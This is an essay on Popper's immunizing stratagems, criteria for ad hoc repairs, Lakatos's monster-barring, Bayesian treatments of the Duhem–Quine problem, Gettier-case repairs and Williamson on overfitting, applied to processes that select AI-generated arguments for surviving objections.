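# Immunizing stratagems when arguments are selected for surviving objections

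## Popper on evading refutation, and arguments selected for surviving objections

An immunizing stratagem protects a claim from refutation by making it less exposed to objections, without making the claim any better. The idea comes chiefly from the philosopher of science Karl Popper (1902–1994), who noticed that anyone determined to keep a theory can always do so by adding an assumption that explains away the bad result, changing what a word means, or blaming the test. Popper was thinking of people, mostly scientists, but the same moves matter in any process that produces many arguments and keeps those that survive objections. AI developers have a reason to build such processes for subjects like philosophy, where there is no answer key. If evasions survive objections at least as well as good arguments do, the process will accumulate evasions.

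Popper came to the problem as a young man in Vienna in 1919. In *Science; Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalled that his friends who admired Marx, Freud and Adler were impressed above all by how much these theories could explain, which seemed to be practically everything in their fields. He came to see this as a weakness. In his intellectual autobiography, *Unended Quest*, he wrote that he was most struck that Einstein, by contrast, had said in advance that general relativity would be untenable if gravity did not shift spectral lines towards the red.

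### What a claim rules out

Popper defined a refutable theory in *Falsifiability*, the fourth chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, which he published in German in 1934. He used the term "basic statements" for all conceivable statements, true or false, that report a single observable event. A theory is falsifiable if it contradicts at least some basic statements, and those are its potential falsifiers. The theory implies that its potential falsifiers are false, but it doesn't imply anything about whether the other basic statements are true.

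Popper (1996), in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, illustrated this with two statements. "All swans are white" contradicts the report that a black swan stood in front of a certain statue in a Vienna park between ten and eleven on the morning of 16 May 1934. It doesn't matter that the report is false, because it could have been true. But no report contradicts "All human actions are egotistic", because a believer can suppose a hidden selfish motive behind any act of kindness.

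From here it is a short step to content, meaning how much a claim rules out. In Popper's phrase, "the more a theory forbids, the more it tells us." He later put a measure on this. Write p(a) for the logical probability of a claim a, roughly how likely it is to be true before any evidence comes in. Its content is then

Ct(a) = 1 − p(a).

Suppose somebody is about to throw a fair die. "It will show a six" has probability 1/6 and content 5/6, or about 0.83. "It will show an even number" has content 0.5, and "it will show some number from one to six" has content 0. A forecaster who predicts a six and then, when questioned, retreats to an even number triples the chance of being right but loses two fifths of the content. Adding an exception also reduces content. If one thrower in ten is left-handed, and handedness doesn't affect the roll, then "it will show a six unless the thrower is left-handed"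 has probability 1 − (5/6 × 9/10) = 0.25 and content 0.75.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) took a similar approach in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*. They identified the information in a sentence with its content and used logical probability to define several measures of it. On any measure like Popper's, content falls exactly as probability rises, so a person who cares only about being right should claim as little as possible. In a later chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper concluded that high probability cannot be an aim of science.

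On this measure, a self-contradictory claim has the highest possible content because its probability is zero, so nobody should want content alone. The measure also causes difficulty for philosophical claims. Philosophers usually take a true thesis about, say, the nature of lying to hold in every possible case, which would give it a probability of one and no content. For claims like that, it is safer to compare what they exclude than to compare their probabilities. One claim has more content than another if it excludes every case the other excludes and some more besides. A "case" here is a conceivable situation together with a verdict on it, such as "this man lied, and he did not mean to deceive anyone". A thesis is exposed to the extent that people could come to accept the verdict in a case it excludes without first consulting the thesis.

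### Four ways out

Nothing in the definition stops a determined defender from refusing to give a theory up. Popper admitted this from the start, and put the objection in the mouth of an imaginary conventionalist. Conventionalists held that the laws of nature are our own free creations. We call a clock accurate only if the movements we measure with it obey the mechanics we have already adopted, so no reading of a clock could count against that mechanics. Section 19 of *Falsifiability* lists what such a person can do when an experiment goes wrong:

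1. Add an ad hoc auxiliary hypothesis, an extra assumption whose job is to restore agreement with the result.
2. Change a definition, so that the awkward case no longer falls under the theory's terms.
3. Doubt the experimenter. The observation lacks support, or it is unscientific, or the experimenter lied.
4. Doubt the acumen of the theoretician. Popper's example was a critic who does not believe that anyone will ever derive the theory of electricity from Newton's theory of gravitation. The philosopher Hugo Dingler did believe it, and a defender in his position can reply that the critic is not clever enough to see how.

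Popper's swan example shows the second move most plainly. He imagined someone who sees a black swan and replies that it cannot be a swan, because whiteness is essential to swans. This reply keeps the wording of "all swans are white" but makes it impossible for any bird to refute the claim.

These moves are not always faults. Popper allowed that a physicist may sometimes be right to doubt the experimenter when the report concerns occult phenomena. He also did not think his list was complete. Section 6 of the book, which Alan Forrester reproduces in *Popper vs Conventionalism* on his blog Conjectures and Refutations, describes the bluntest evasion, which is to refuse, without logical inconsistency, to acknowledge any falsifying experience.

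Popper conceded the conventionalist's whole argument. Nobody can tell from a theory's logical form whether it is open to refutation or a set of definitions in disguise, because that depends on how people treat it when evidence counts against it. He therefore proposed that scientists decide not to rescue their theories by such stratagems, and he added rules for telling which rescues are acceptable.

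Popper originally called these moves "conventionalist stratagems". He later adopted the word "immunize", which he credited to the German philosopher Hans Albert, citing Albert's 1967 book *Marktsoziologie und Entscheidungslogik*, and he called his own older term very clumsy. While correcting the proofs, Popper added that David Miller had drawn his attention to a footnote by the philosopher Arthur Pap, in a 1963 volume on Carnap, that already used "immunization" in this sense. Albert's *Model Platonism* (2012) is the English version of an essay also from 1963, which criticised neoclassical economics for devices that shield it from contrary evidence. But Pap had died in 1959, so he must have written his footnote some years before that essay came out. Popper did get the word from Albert, but Albert probably wasn't the first to use it.

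### Keeping whatever survives

Popper described science as a kind of selection. He wrote in section 6 that its aim is to pick out from competing theories the one that is comparatively "the fittest, by exposing them all to the fiercest struggle for survival."

A process that selects arguments has the same structure. A generator, which may be a language model, a search procedure or a person, produces the arguments. A critic raises objections, and a judge decides whether each objection succeeds. Selection pressure increases with the number of drafts the generator tries, the number of objections a draft has to survive, or the number of training steps the developer runs. In the simplest version, the generator writes a hundred replies to an objection, the critic attacks each one, and the developer keeps those the judge passes. With training, the developer also adjusts the model to make replies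 like the survivors more likely.

Developers select arguments this way because some fields have no better test. A developer can check a model's arithmetic against the right answers and test its programs by running them. Nobody has a list of right answers about free will or the nature of lying, and the experts disagree. But competent people can often recognise a bad argument once somebody has shown them what is wrong with it, so developers use critics' failure to refute an argument as a proxy for its soundness.

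Popper's remedy relied on scientists deciding not to evade refutation. It does not automatically carry over to selecting arguments for surviving objections, because that process involves no such decision unless somebody builds one in. If the judge does not count evasions as failures, evasive arguments pass, even if nobody meant to evade anything.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 replies to an objection, of which 100 are honest repairs, 200 are evasions and 700 fail to answer it. Suppose also that honest repairs survive each round of objections 60% of the time, because they leave the claim exposed, while evasions survive 90% of the time and non-answers 5%. After one round, 60 honest repairs, 180 evasions and 35 non-answers remain. After five rounds, about 8 honest repairs and 118 evasions remain, and the non-answers are gone. The ratio of evasions to honest repairs has risen from two to one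 to about fifteen to one, though the generator never changed and had no bias toward evasion. The survivors would also look better than the original thousand, since the obvious failures have been removed. The result depends on the pass rates, which in turn depend on the critic and the judge. If the 60% and 90% rates were swapped, honest repairs would outnumber evasions by nearly four to one after five rounds.

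Human beliefs can go through something similar. Blancke, Boudry and Braeckman (2018), in *Whence pseudoscience?*, treat pseudoscience epidemiologically, looking for the factors that make some beliefs spread widely while others do not. Such an explanation can work even if nobody set out to protect the belief. In psychology, *Disruption, self-presentation and defensive tactics at the threshold of learning* proposes studying defensiveness through observable tactics, the things people do and say to resist an unwelcome meaning, rather than through the unconscious mechanisms that earlier work had looked to. This approach suits arguments written by a machine, because a reader can often tell from the exchange whether a reply evades the objection, even with no view on what, if anything, the machine intended.

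### The witness everyone disbelieves

Many philosophers have built into their definitions of lying the plausible claim that whoever lies intends to deceive. The objection to this claim is the bald-faced lie. Suppose a witness testifies that he didn't see a crime, when everyone in court knows that he did, and he knows that they know. He seems plainly to be lying, but he cannot be hoping to deceive anybody. Perhaps he is afraid of the defendant and wants no testimony of his on the record.

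A defender who will not give the claim up has plenty of replies:

- Patch: whoever lies intends to deceive, except when testifying in court.
- Shrink: people who lie often intend to deceive.
- Equivocate: the claim meant only that lying has something to do with deception (and a page later it again means that every liar intends to deceive).
- Redefine: the witness is not "lying" in the proper sense, because lying in the proper sense requires an intention to deceive.
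- Make untestable: the witness does intend to deceive, at a level that neither he nor anyone else can detect.
- Complicate: intention comes in seven grades, each defined partly through the others, and forty pages of argument establish that the witness has the fifth.

The patch is what Popper calls an ad hoc hypothesis, and the redefinition is the same move as in the white swan example. His other two evasions also have counterparts. In this field, people's judgments about cases serve as experiments, so a defender can doubt the experimenter by saying that anyone who calls the witness a liar has a poor sense of how the word is used. Or the defender can promise that a better philosopher will one day find the missing intention.

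An honest defender could instead drop the claim and propose that to lie is to assert what one believes false. The witness then counts as a liar, whatever he hoped to achieve. In doing so, the defender admits that the first claim was wrong and offers a new one that critics can attack. They can dispute its implication that a person who misleads others with carefully chosen truths has not lied, or that a person who asserts what he believes false has lied even if it turns out to be true. They can also ask whether the witness asserts anything, given that he knows nobody will believe him.

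Comparing what the claims exclude identifies the patch, because the patched claim excludes only part of what the original did. But this comparison isn't enough to tell a good repair from a bad one, because it can't rank the good repair against the original when each excludes something the other allows. The original excludes lies told without any intention to deceive, while the repair excludes lies in which the speaker asserts nothing he disbelieves.

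The complaint that replies like the six above leave us with "less informative" arguments could mean either of two things. The surviving claim may have less content, as when "whoever lies" becomes "people who lie often". Or its survival may be weaker evidence that it is sound, because it would have survived either way. Each problem can occur without the other. Everyone can be confident that "some liars intend to deceive" is true, and its only defect is that it rules out so little. The theory with seven grades of intention may rule out as much as the original did, but if no critic can follow it, its survival is very weak evidence that it is sound.

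People have also raised the doubt about evidence against Popper's own philosophy, whose central notions he kept nearly unchanged through decades of objections. Garcia-Duque (2002), in *Four Central Issues in Popper's Theory of Science*, reports that many people took this as a sign that Popper did not really accept criticism, despite what he said. Garcia-Duque, who defends him, suspects that most of the objections were less apt than they first seemed. The survival of these notions is compatible with either account, and choosing between them requires examining the objections and Popper's answers.

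## When a repair saves a claim honestly and when it is ad hoc

To predict where Uranus will be next month, an astronomer needs Newton's law of gravitation, a list of the bodies that pull on Uranus, their masses and positions, and some optics to interpret what the telescope shows. If Uranus turns up somewhere else, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the observation doesn't show which. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics early in the twentieth century, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended it in 1951 to all our beliefs, including mathematics and logic. In *How to never be wrong*, Gershman (2018) infers from this that a theory can resist refutation as long as its defenders can find new auxiliary hypotheses, the extra assumptions that connect it to observations.

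The Duhem–Quine point applies to philosophical claims too. The example of a witness telling a bald-faced lie refutes "whoever lies intends to deceive" only if the witness is in fact lying and has no hope of deceiving anyone. A defender can keep the claim by rejecting either assumption.

Popper had accepted this well before Quine wrote, and sometimes it is right to blame something other than the theory. Kelly, in *The Duhem-Quine Thesis Reconsidered*, gives an example from September 2011, when physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, recorded neutrinos travelling 0.002% faster than light. The physicists kept relativity and presumed that something else had gone wrong. Later experiments failed to reproduce the result, and the cause turned out to be a loose fibre-optic cable. Kelly argues that blaming the equipment was legitimate here, even though it sounds like an immunizing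 stratagem, because the physicists could test the explanation independently.

### Popper's rules for repairs

Section 20 of *Falsifiability* has a rule for each of the four evasions on Popper's list:

- An auxiliary hypothesis is acceptable only if it does not make the whole system less testable. It should make the system more testable, so that the system rules out more than before.
- Scientists may change a definition if the change is useful, but they must then re-examine the system as if it were new. They may not quietly alter the use of words that have no explicit definition.
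- If other people can repeat an experiment, a defender must either accept it or produce a counter-experiment.
- Everyone may disregard a bare promise that somebody will one day derive the missing result.

Popper made an exception for small assumptions about single events, which he thought were harmless. An example is the assumption that a measurement nobody can repeat was a mistake.

Popper's rule about definitions matters a lot when a process selects arguments for survival. Suppose a claim about lying has survived forty objections, and the generator then changes what "deceive" means so that the claim survives the forty-first. Under the rule, this is a new claim, and the critic has to raise the first forty objections again because nobody knows whether it would survive them.

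### Two planets, a particle and the ether

Astronomers found that Uranus did not move quite as Newton's theory required. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated that the pull of an unknown planet could explain the discrepancy, and a year later observers found Neptune. Le Verrier and Adams had introduced the planet purely to remove an anomaly, but it was a good repair by Popper's rule because it implied that astronomers would see a planet if they pointed a telescope at a certain part of the sky.

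Le Verrier then tried the same thing with Mercury, whose orbit was also slightly off, by postulating a planet called Vulcan close to the Sun. Several astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died believing in it, but it does not exist. According to Gershman, general relativity discredited Vulcan by precisely explaining Mercury's orbit without an extra planet. Boudry (2013), in *The Hypothesis That Saves the Day*, thinks astronomers dropped it mainly because nobody could explain why such a planet should be invisible from Earth. Scott (2011), in *Moving Too Fast*, counts neither Neptune nor Vulcan as ad hoc. That seems right even for Vulcan, since a repair can be honest and false. Vulcan would have become an evasion if its defenders had then said that no instrument could ever detect it.

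The neutrino is a harder case. In some radioactive decays energy seemed to disappear, and in 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle was carrying it away. Nobody then knew how to detect such a particle, and physicists first detected it in 1956. Boudry lists Pauli's hypothesis among the cases on which philosophers are divided. Following the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, he notes that later developments can make it possible to test a hypothesis that at first had no known test. So a critic who rejects every repair that can't yet be tested will sometimes reject a good one.

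Popper's example of a bad repair was the contraction hypothesis. Physicists in the late nineteenth century thought that light travelled through a medium called the ether, but Albert Michelson and Edward Morley could not detect the Earth's motion through it. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that bodies moving through the ether shrink by just enough to hide the effect. Popper wrongly wrote that this had no falsifiable consequences. *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation* (Bamford, 1989) recounts that Grünbaum argued that the hypothesis was independently testable, and that Popper accepted the correction. The contraction by itself implies that an apparatus with arms of unequal length should give a varying result as the Earth changes speed. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike looked for that variation in 1932 and did not find it. Popper then suggested that there might be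 degrees of ad hocness, but Bamford replies that a hypothesis either has an independent test or doesn't.

### Judging a series of repairs

Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's whose *Proofs and Refutations* examined how mathematicians repair definitions, thought it was a mistake to judge repairs one at a time. On his account, scientists work within a research programme, which has a hard core of claims they do not give up and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses they adjust when something goes wrong. The programme is progressive if the adjustments keep leading to predictions of new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only account for facts that other people have already found.

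Lakatos also distinguished three senses in which an adjustment can be ad hoc. It is ad hoc in the first sense if it predicts nothing new, in the second if it makes new predictions but none succeed, and in the third if it makes successful predictions but is still an arbitrary patch, unconnected with the ideas that guide the programme. Positing the planet Vulcan was ad hoc in the second sense, though that verdict is harsh because anyone could test the hypothesis by looking for the planet.

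A progressive record probably does not show that the hard core is true. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, points out that Lakatos conceded that scientists can defend any hard core "progressively". Popper had noticed an easy way to start doing this, in a passage that Bamford discusses. A defender can use "and" to join an ad hoc theory to an unrelated, untested prediction, which makes the combination independently testable. Popper therefore also required a theory to pass some of its new tests.

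That requirement is weaker against a generator that produces repairs in bulk. Suppose it attaches an unrelated prediction to each of 1,000 ad hoc repairs, and each prediction has a one in twenty chance of coming true. About fifty repairs will then come with a successful new prediction. Bamford observes that an arbitrary addition of this kind would still strike us as ad hoc even if it passed its test. A critic can catch such additions by removing the repair and checking whether there is still as much reason to expect the prediction to come true. Without Neptune, there is no reason to expect a new point of light in that part of the sky, whereas an unrelated prediction is just as likely to come true without the repair.

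### Sharing the blame by probability

Bayesians represent beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. They think they can work out how to divide the blame between the central claim and the auxiliary, using an approach that Mayo traces to a 1979 paper by Jon Dorling. The probabilities here are degrees of confidence given what a person already knows, not the logical probabilities Popper used to measure content.

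Gershman uses a formula that the philosopher Michael Strevens published in 2001. Let h be the central claim, a the auxiliary and d the troublesome observation. Assume that d shows that h and a are not both true, and that it has no other bearing on h. Then

P(h|d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a|h)) / (1 − P(a|h) × P(h)).

The numerator is the probability that h is true and a is false. The denominator is the probability that they are not both true.

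Suppose an astronomer in 1840 is 90% confident in Newton's law. She is 50% confident that the known planets are the only bodies noticeably disturbing Uranus, whether or not the law is true. Before she considers the anomaly, her probabilities are:

| | No unknown body | Unknown body |
|---|---|---|
| Law true | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Law false | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The anomaly rules out the case in which the law is true and there is no unknown body. The remaining cases have a total probability of 0.55, and those in which the law is true account for 0.45 of it, so her confidence in the law falls only from 90% to 0.45/0.55, or 82%. Her confidence that there is no unknown body falls from 50% to 9%, so she is right to blame the list of planets. Bamford reaches a similar verdict, without using probabilities, about the real astronomers, who knew so little about the region beyond Uranus that the assumption of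 no further planet was merely convenient.

If she had been 95% sure that there was no unknown body, the same observation would have cut her confidence in the law to 31%. Someone defending "whoever lies intends to deceive" is closer to this position. The auxiliary there is that people judge the witness case correctly, and most of us are surer of that than of any general claim about liars. By the same formula, someone who starts out 70% confident in the general claim and 95% confident in the judgment about the witness should end up about 10% confident in the claim.

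The formula rests on the strong assumption that all the remaining possibilities make the observation certain. Suppose instead that an unknown body would produce the observed motion only one time in five, while the possibilities in which the law is false still make it certain. The law's probability then falls to 47% instead of 82%. A defender can avoid this larger drop by tailoring the auxiliary to fit the observation, but a tailored auxiliary should have a lower prior probability, since "there is a body of this mass in this place" is less likely than "there is some body or other".

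Gershman defends the assumption as a description of how people think and does not claim to show that they ought to think this way. He cites evidence that people expect causes to be few and to work nearly every time. In one experiment, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it. He also accepts that the account contains no special category of bad repair. "Ad hoc" is just a label for hypotheses that had a low probability beforehand but would make the observation very likely.

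In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, Mayo objects that a Bayesian reconstruction of the problem doesn't show which hypothesis scientists ought to blame. This is a serious worry for arguments selected for surviving objections, because a defender who starts with enough confidence in a claim can blame something else every time and still follow the Bayesian formula perfectly. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) defends a Popperian alternative, in which scientists assess auxiliary hypotheses by how well they have stood up to tests of their own.

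A Bayesian can agree about the value of such tests, as the astronomer's case shows. If observers find an unknown planet, but its position has no bearing on the law, her confidence in the law only returns from 82% to the original 90%. If they instead find the planet where the law implied it would be, and the chance of finding it there was only one in twenty if the law was false, her confidence rises to over 99%. In this example, the law gains support only because the repair also led to a prediction that could have failed.

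### Whether the fault is in the repair or in the person

Bamford thinks the idea of avoiding a refutation is incoherent. A refutation, in the ordinary sense, is a proof that a theory is false. A true theory therefore has no refutation to avoid, and a refuted theory is false whatever its defenders do next. When Marxists reinterpreted Marx's theory after the Russian Revolution, Popper said they had immunized it. Bamford replies that they had replaced it with another theory, and that whatever refuted the old one still does. By contrast, when he immunizes his cat against a disease, it remains the same cat. Adding an assumption to a refuted theory doesn't help either, because the combination of a false theory and any assumption is also false.

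Bamford is right about the logic, but the practical problem remains. He accepts that people can protect a belief by refusing to look at counter-arguments. They can also keep a sentence while changing its meaning, and in a process that selects written arguments, the sentence is what readers see at the end. A judge therefore has to check that the surviving claim is the one the critic attacked.

Bamford's other complaint is that "ad hoc" mixes psychology with logic. The phrase ordinarily means "for this particular purpose", but Popper also used it to mean that a hypothesis has no independent test. The Neptune hypothesis was ad hoc in the ordinary sense but not in Popper's. Scott imagines two scientists, Kevin and Brian, who introduce the same hypothesis on the same evidence. Kevin sees that it will predict other phenomena, while Brian wants to please a president who funds work that saves the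 old theory. It would be odd to call the hypothesis ad hoc when Brian proposes it but not when Kevin does. Scott concludes that ad hocness is a fault of procedure. It occurs when contrary evidence leads scientists to accept a hypothesis that does not follow from the core of their theory, its auxiliaries and that evidence taken together.

Boudry still finds some use for motives. Someone desperate to save a theory is more likely to produce a biased repair, so desperation is a reason to look harder, but the repair may still be good. His own test is whether a move merely explains away the anomaly, without yielding an independent prediction or some other explanatory gain. A move is more suspect if nothing limits its use. For example, some parapsychologists have suggested that sceptical observers give off a negative psychic force that cancels the normal one, which could excuse almost any failed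 experiment. A move is also more suspect if its defenders forget about it when they don't need it, like an astrologer who brings up the stars at the moment of conception only after a prediction from the birth date has failed. A critic can look for both signs in a written exchange without knowing anyone's motives, so a critic can also use them on arguments from a language model.

A repair gives no support to the claim it was meant to save if it serves the opposite conclusion equally well. When Galileo reported mountains on the Moon, the Aristotelian Lodovico delle Colombe answered that a transparent crystal filled the valleys and made the surface perfectly smooth. In a version of the story that Bamford quotes and disputes, the substance is undetectable, and Galileo agrees that it exists but insists that it is piled on top of the mountains, making them even higher. Bamford points out that the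 real Colombe's crystal was testable, since it would stop anyone from climbing the mountains it encased.

### Objections the repair was not built to answer

These accounts disagree about definitions, but most look for some benefit beyond removing the original problem. In philosophy, that benefit will rarely be a new observation. *Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, which covers both philosophical and scientific puzzles, calls a solution ad hoc if no explanation backs it or if it fails to diagnose the problem. This standard helps a human reader, but a generator can write something that looks like a diagnosis for almost any patch. Votsis, in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters within*, argues that if machines are to take over scientific tasks, people will have to make rules like the one against ad hoc hypotheses precise enough to compute. He also warns that not everyone shares the intuitions behind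 the usual definitions.

A more practical test is whether the repaired claim answers objections it was not built to answer. The critic should choose these objections before seeing the repair, or a second critic who has seen only the original claim should write them. The new objections should differ from the old one in more than names and places. The repaired claim should get credit only when it implies a verdict that could have been wrong. Otherwise a claim as weak as "some liars intend to deceive" would pass, since it is compatible with nearly everything.

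The claim "whoever lies intends to deceive" fails for a witness who lies in court without intending to deceive anyone. One repair adds "except when testifying in court". Another replaces the claim with "to lie is to assert what one believes false". Both repairs handle the witness, but they differ on a government spokesman who denies on television that troops have crossed a border, while the screen behind him shows them crossing, and who knows that nobody will believe him. He seems to be lying, but the first repair implies that he isn't, so its defender has to add an exception for spokesmen. The second correctly counts him as lying without any change. It also explains why the original claim looked plausible, since people who assert what they believe false usually do so to deceive.

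Next, suppose an actor playing Macbeth says on stage that he has killed the king. The patched claim doesn't settle whether the actor is lying, because it describes liars without specifying who counts as one. The replacement implies that he isn't lying, provided that speaking a part is not asserting. Most people would agree that he is neither asserting nor lying, so this is a second success for the replacement, although it now depends heavily on what "assert" means.

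A harder case for the replacement definition is a man who signs a letter "your obedient servant" and believes that he is nothing of the kind. Hardly anyone would call him a liar. A defender can reply that he isn't asserting anything either, and this may be true. But if the only evidence for this is that the remark would otherwise count against the definition, the defender is making an ad hoc repair to "assert". To avoid this, the defender needs an account of assertion that also covers remarks unrelated to lying, such as guesses, promises and jokes, so that critics can test it on those cases.

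## Repairing a definition one counterexample at a time

Philosophers and mathematicians test a general claim mainly by looking for a counterexample, a single case that the claim gets wrong. For example, a witness who lies without hoping to deceive anyone is a counterexample to the claim that all liars intend to deceive. Somebody then repairs the claim, somebody else finds another counterexample, and the process repeats. The repairs can improve the claim or only make it longer, depending on how people make them.

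### Euler's formula and its monsters

The best-known study of such repairs is a dialogue. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, imagined a teacher and his pupils arguing about polyhedra, which are roughly solids with flat faces, and used the footnotes to show that real mathematicians had held the pupils' positions. The class starts from a conjecture that Leonhard Euler published in the 1750s. If a polyhedron has V corners, E edges and F faces, then

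V − E + F = 2.

A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof based on an idea of Augustin-Louis Cauchy's:

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. Only a face has gone, so the formula holds if V − E + F is 1 for the flat network.
2. Draw diagonals until every face in the network is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
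3. Remove the triangles one by one. Each time, either one edge and one face disappear, or two edges, one corner and one face do, so the total again stays the same. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

A pupil objects that removing a triangle from the middle of the network takes away a face and nothing else. This refutes the third step of the proof, but the cube still satisfies the formula, so the fault is in that step, not the formula. After another similar objection, the teacher says only that some order of removal will work, and refuses to pretend he had meant this all along.

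The next objection does contradict the claim. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Simon Lhuilier had noticed this exception in the 1810s thanks to a friend's mineral collection, where some crystals had other crystals inside them.

A pupil called Delta replies that the hollow cube is a monster, not a polyhedron. He defines a polyhedron as a surface, which makes the hollow cube two polyhedra, one inside the other. Someone then joins two triangular pyramids along an edge, making a single surface for which V − E + F = 3, and Delta adds that exactly two faces must meet at each edge. When someone produces a picture frame, with a total of 0, he adds a condition about planes that pass through the hole. Lakatos calls this method monster-barring. An exasperated classmate suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for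 which V − E + F = 2. That would end the argument, but it would also make the formula empty, because it would be true by definition, like "all swans are white" if being white is part of being a swan.

Another pupil doubts the observation instead. A spiky solid has twelve star-shaped faces and a total of −6, but he insists that it really has sixty triangular faces, which makes the total 2. The French mathematician Louis Poinsot seems to have persuaded himself of something similar. He reported star-shaped exceptions in 1809, but in 1858 he wrote that the formula held for every polyhedron.

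A pupil called Beta accepts the counterexamples and lists them as exceptions. He says the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. The teacher reminds him of the joined pyramids, so he adds "or multiple structure". This exception-barring is more honest than monster-barring, because Beta openly narrows his claim. But he has no reason to think his list is complete. Lhuilier and his editor were sure they had found all the exceptions, but twenty years later Friedrich Hessel found the joined pyramids. Beta then retreats to convex polyhedra, those without dents or holes. This is safer, but it excludes far too many polyhedra that satisfy the formula. An L-shaped block isn't convex, yet it has 12 corners, 18 edges and 8 faces, and 12 − 18 + 8 = 2.

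The teacher instead asks which step of the proof fails for the picture frame. The first step fails, because the frame will not stretch flat after losing a face. He turns that step into a condition, so the formula now covers only "simple" polyhedra, those that do stretch flat. Only the picture frame prompted this condition, but the condition also excludes the hollow cube and the joined pyramids, and it lets the L-shaped block back in. Lakatos calls this method lemma-incorporation, a lemma being an intermediate claim in a proof.

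A small cube sitting on top of a larger one refutes the new version. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 11 faces, which gives 3, and it does stretch flat. This time the second step fails, because the top of the large cube is a ring around the base of the small one, and a line from the ring's inner edge to its outer edge doesn't cut it in two. The teacher therefore adds a second condition, that a diagonal must always divide a face into two pieces.

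Only lemma-incorporation shows the class why the formula fails where it does. Delta protects the formula and Beta records its failures, but neither has to look at the proof. The teacher looks for the step that breaks, and so finds out what the formula depends on. A polyhedron with one face removed can be stretched flat exactly when the whole polyhedron could be inflated into a sphere, so the formula turns out to be about how a surface is connected. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) agrees that the class had found something worth distinguishing, but objects to treating proofs and refutations as how mathematicians make such changes. The methods also overlap. Beta remarks that the best exception-barrers analyse the proof carefully, and that the teacher's method is the limiting case of his own.

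Philosophical definitions rarely come with a proof to inspect, and the closest substitute is the reason people first believed the definition. In the case of lying, the mistake in that reasoning was to treat the usual purpose of a lie as part of what lying is.

### Sixty years of repairs to "knowledge"

Many philosophers used to accept that knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with two counterexamples. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is true and he has good reason for it, but hardly any philosopher would say he knows it.

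One early repair ruled out beliefs that rest on a false belief, as Smith's does. In 1967 Alvin Goldman proposed instead that the fact must cause the belief in a suitable way. The coins in Smith's own pocket help make his belief true, but they played no part in his forming it.

Goldman later published a case that threatens both repairs. Henry is driving through a district where, unknown to him, nearly all the barns are painted fronts. He looks at the only real one and thinks, "That's a barn." He doesn't seem to infer this from anything false, and the barn itself causes the belief, but many philosophers judged that he doesn't know. In 1981 Robert Nozick proposed that knowing a claim requires, among other things, that the person would not have believed it if it had been false. Henry fails this test, because a painted front would have convinced him too. Saul Kripke replied by supposing that the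 real barn is red and that nobody could have put up a red front. On Nozick's account, Henry then knows that there is a red barn in front of him but doesn't know that there is a barn.

The repairs to the definition of knowledge don't look like evasions, because their proponents openly gave up the old definition and put forward new ones that critics could attack, as Popper's rules require. But a series of honest repairs can still fail to get anywhere. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Knowledge and the Gettier Problem*, none of the proposed analyses has come close to winning consensus.

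One response was to require a definition to do more than fit the cases. John Greco (2015), in *Post-Gettier Epistemology*, argues that the older method was inadequate, and that a theory of knowledge should also address questions such as why knowledge is valuable and how it bears on action. Like objections that a repair was not designed to answer, these demands are useful because they are hard to meet by adding a clause to handle a single counterexample, such as the fake-barn case.

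### Fitting theories to unreliable verdicts

The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks the trouble lies partly in the counterexamples. In *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024), he accuses philosophers of overfitting, which in statistics means complicating a model until it matches the errors in the data as well as the truth. A draft of the book's second chapter, *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (2023), explains the idea through curve-fitting. A curve with enough adjustable numbers in its equation can pass exactly through any finite set of measurements, including the wrong ones.

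Suppose that y always equals x, and that a scientist measures y when x is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. She gets 0, 1, 3, 3 and 4, so the middle reading is too high by one. A curve with five adjustable numbers fits all five readings perfectly:

y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 4)/4.

At x = 6, this curve predicts y = 51. The best-fitting straight line, y = x + 0.2, misses every reading but predicts 6.2, which is nearly right. She can also tell from the line which reading to suspect, because it misses the bad one by 0.8 and each of the others by only 0.2.

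In philosophy, verdicts about cases, such as the verdict that Smith doesn't know, serve as the data, and the clauses of a definition can be adjusted to fit them. A philosopher adds a condition with "and" when a counterexample shows that the definition is too broad, or an alternative with "or" when it shows that the definition is too narrow. Williamson compares the result to the epicycles that astronomers in Ptolemy's tradition added whenever a planet was out of place. With enough clauses, a definition can match any set of verdicts, and some of those verdicts are probably wrong. If epistemologists rely on forty cases, and each verdict has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all forty are right is 13%.

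He thinks being more careful would not help much, because people reach many verdicts through heuristics, quick rules of thumb they apply without noticing. One of these is to ignore small differences, which leads us to agree that losing one hair never makes a man bald. If we agree to that often enough, we end up denying that a man with no hair is bald. Asking more people will not expose the mistake if they all use the same rule.

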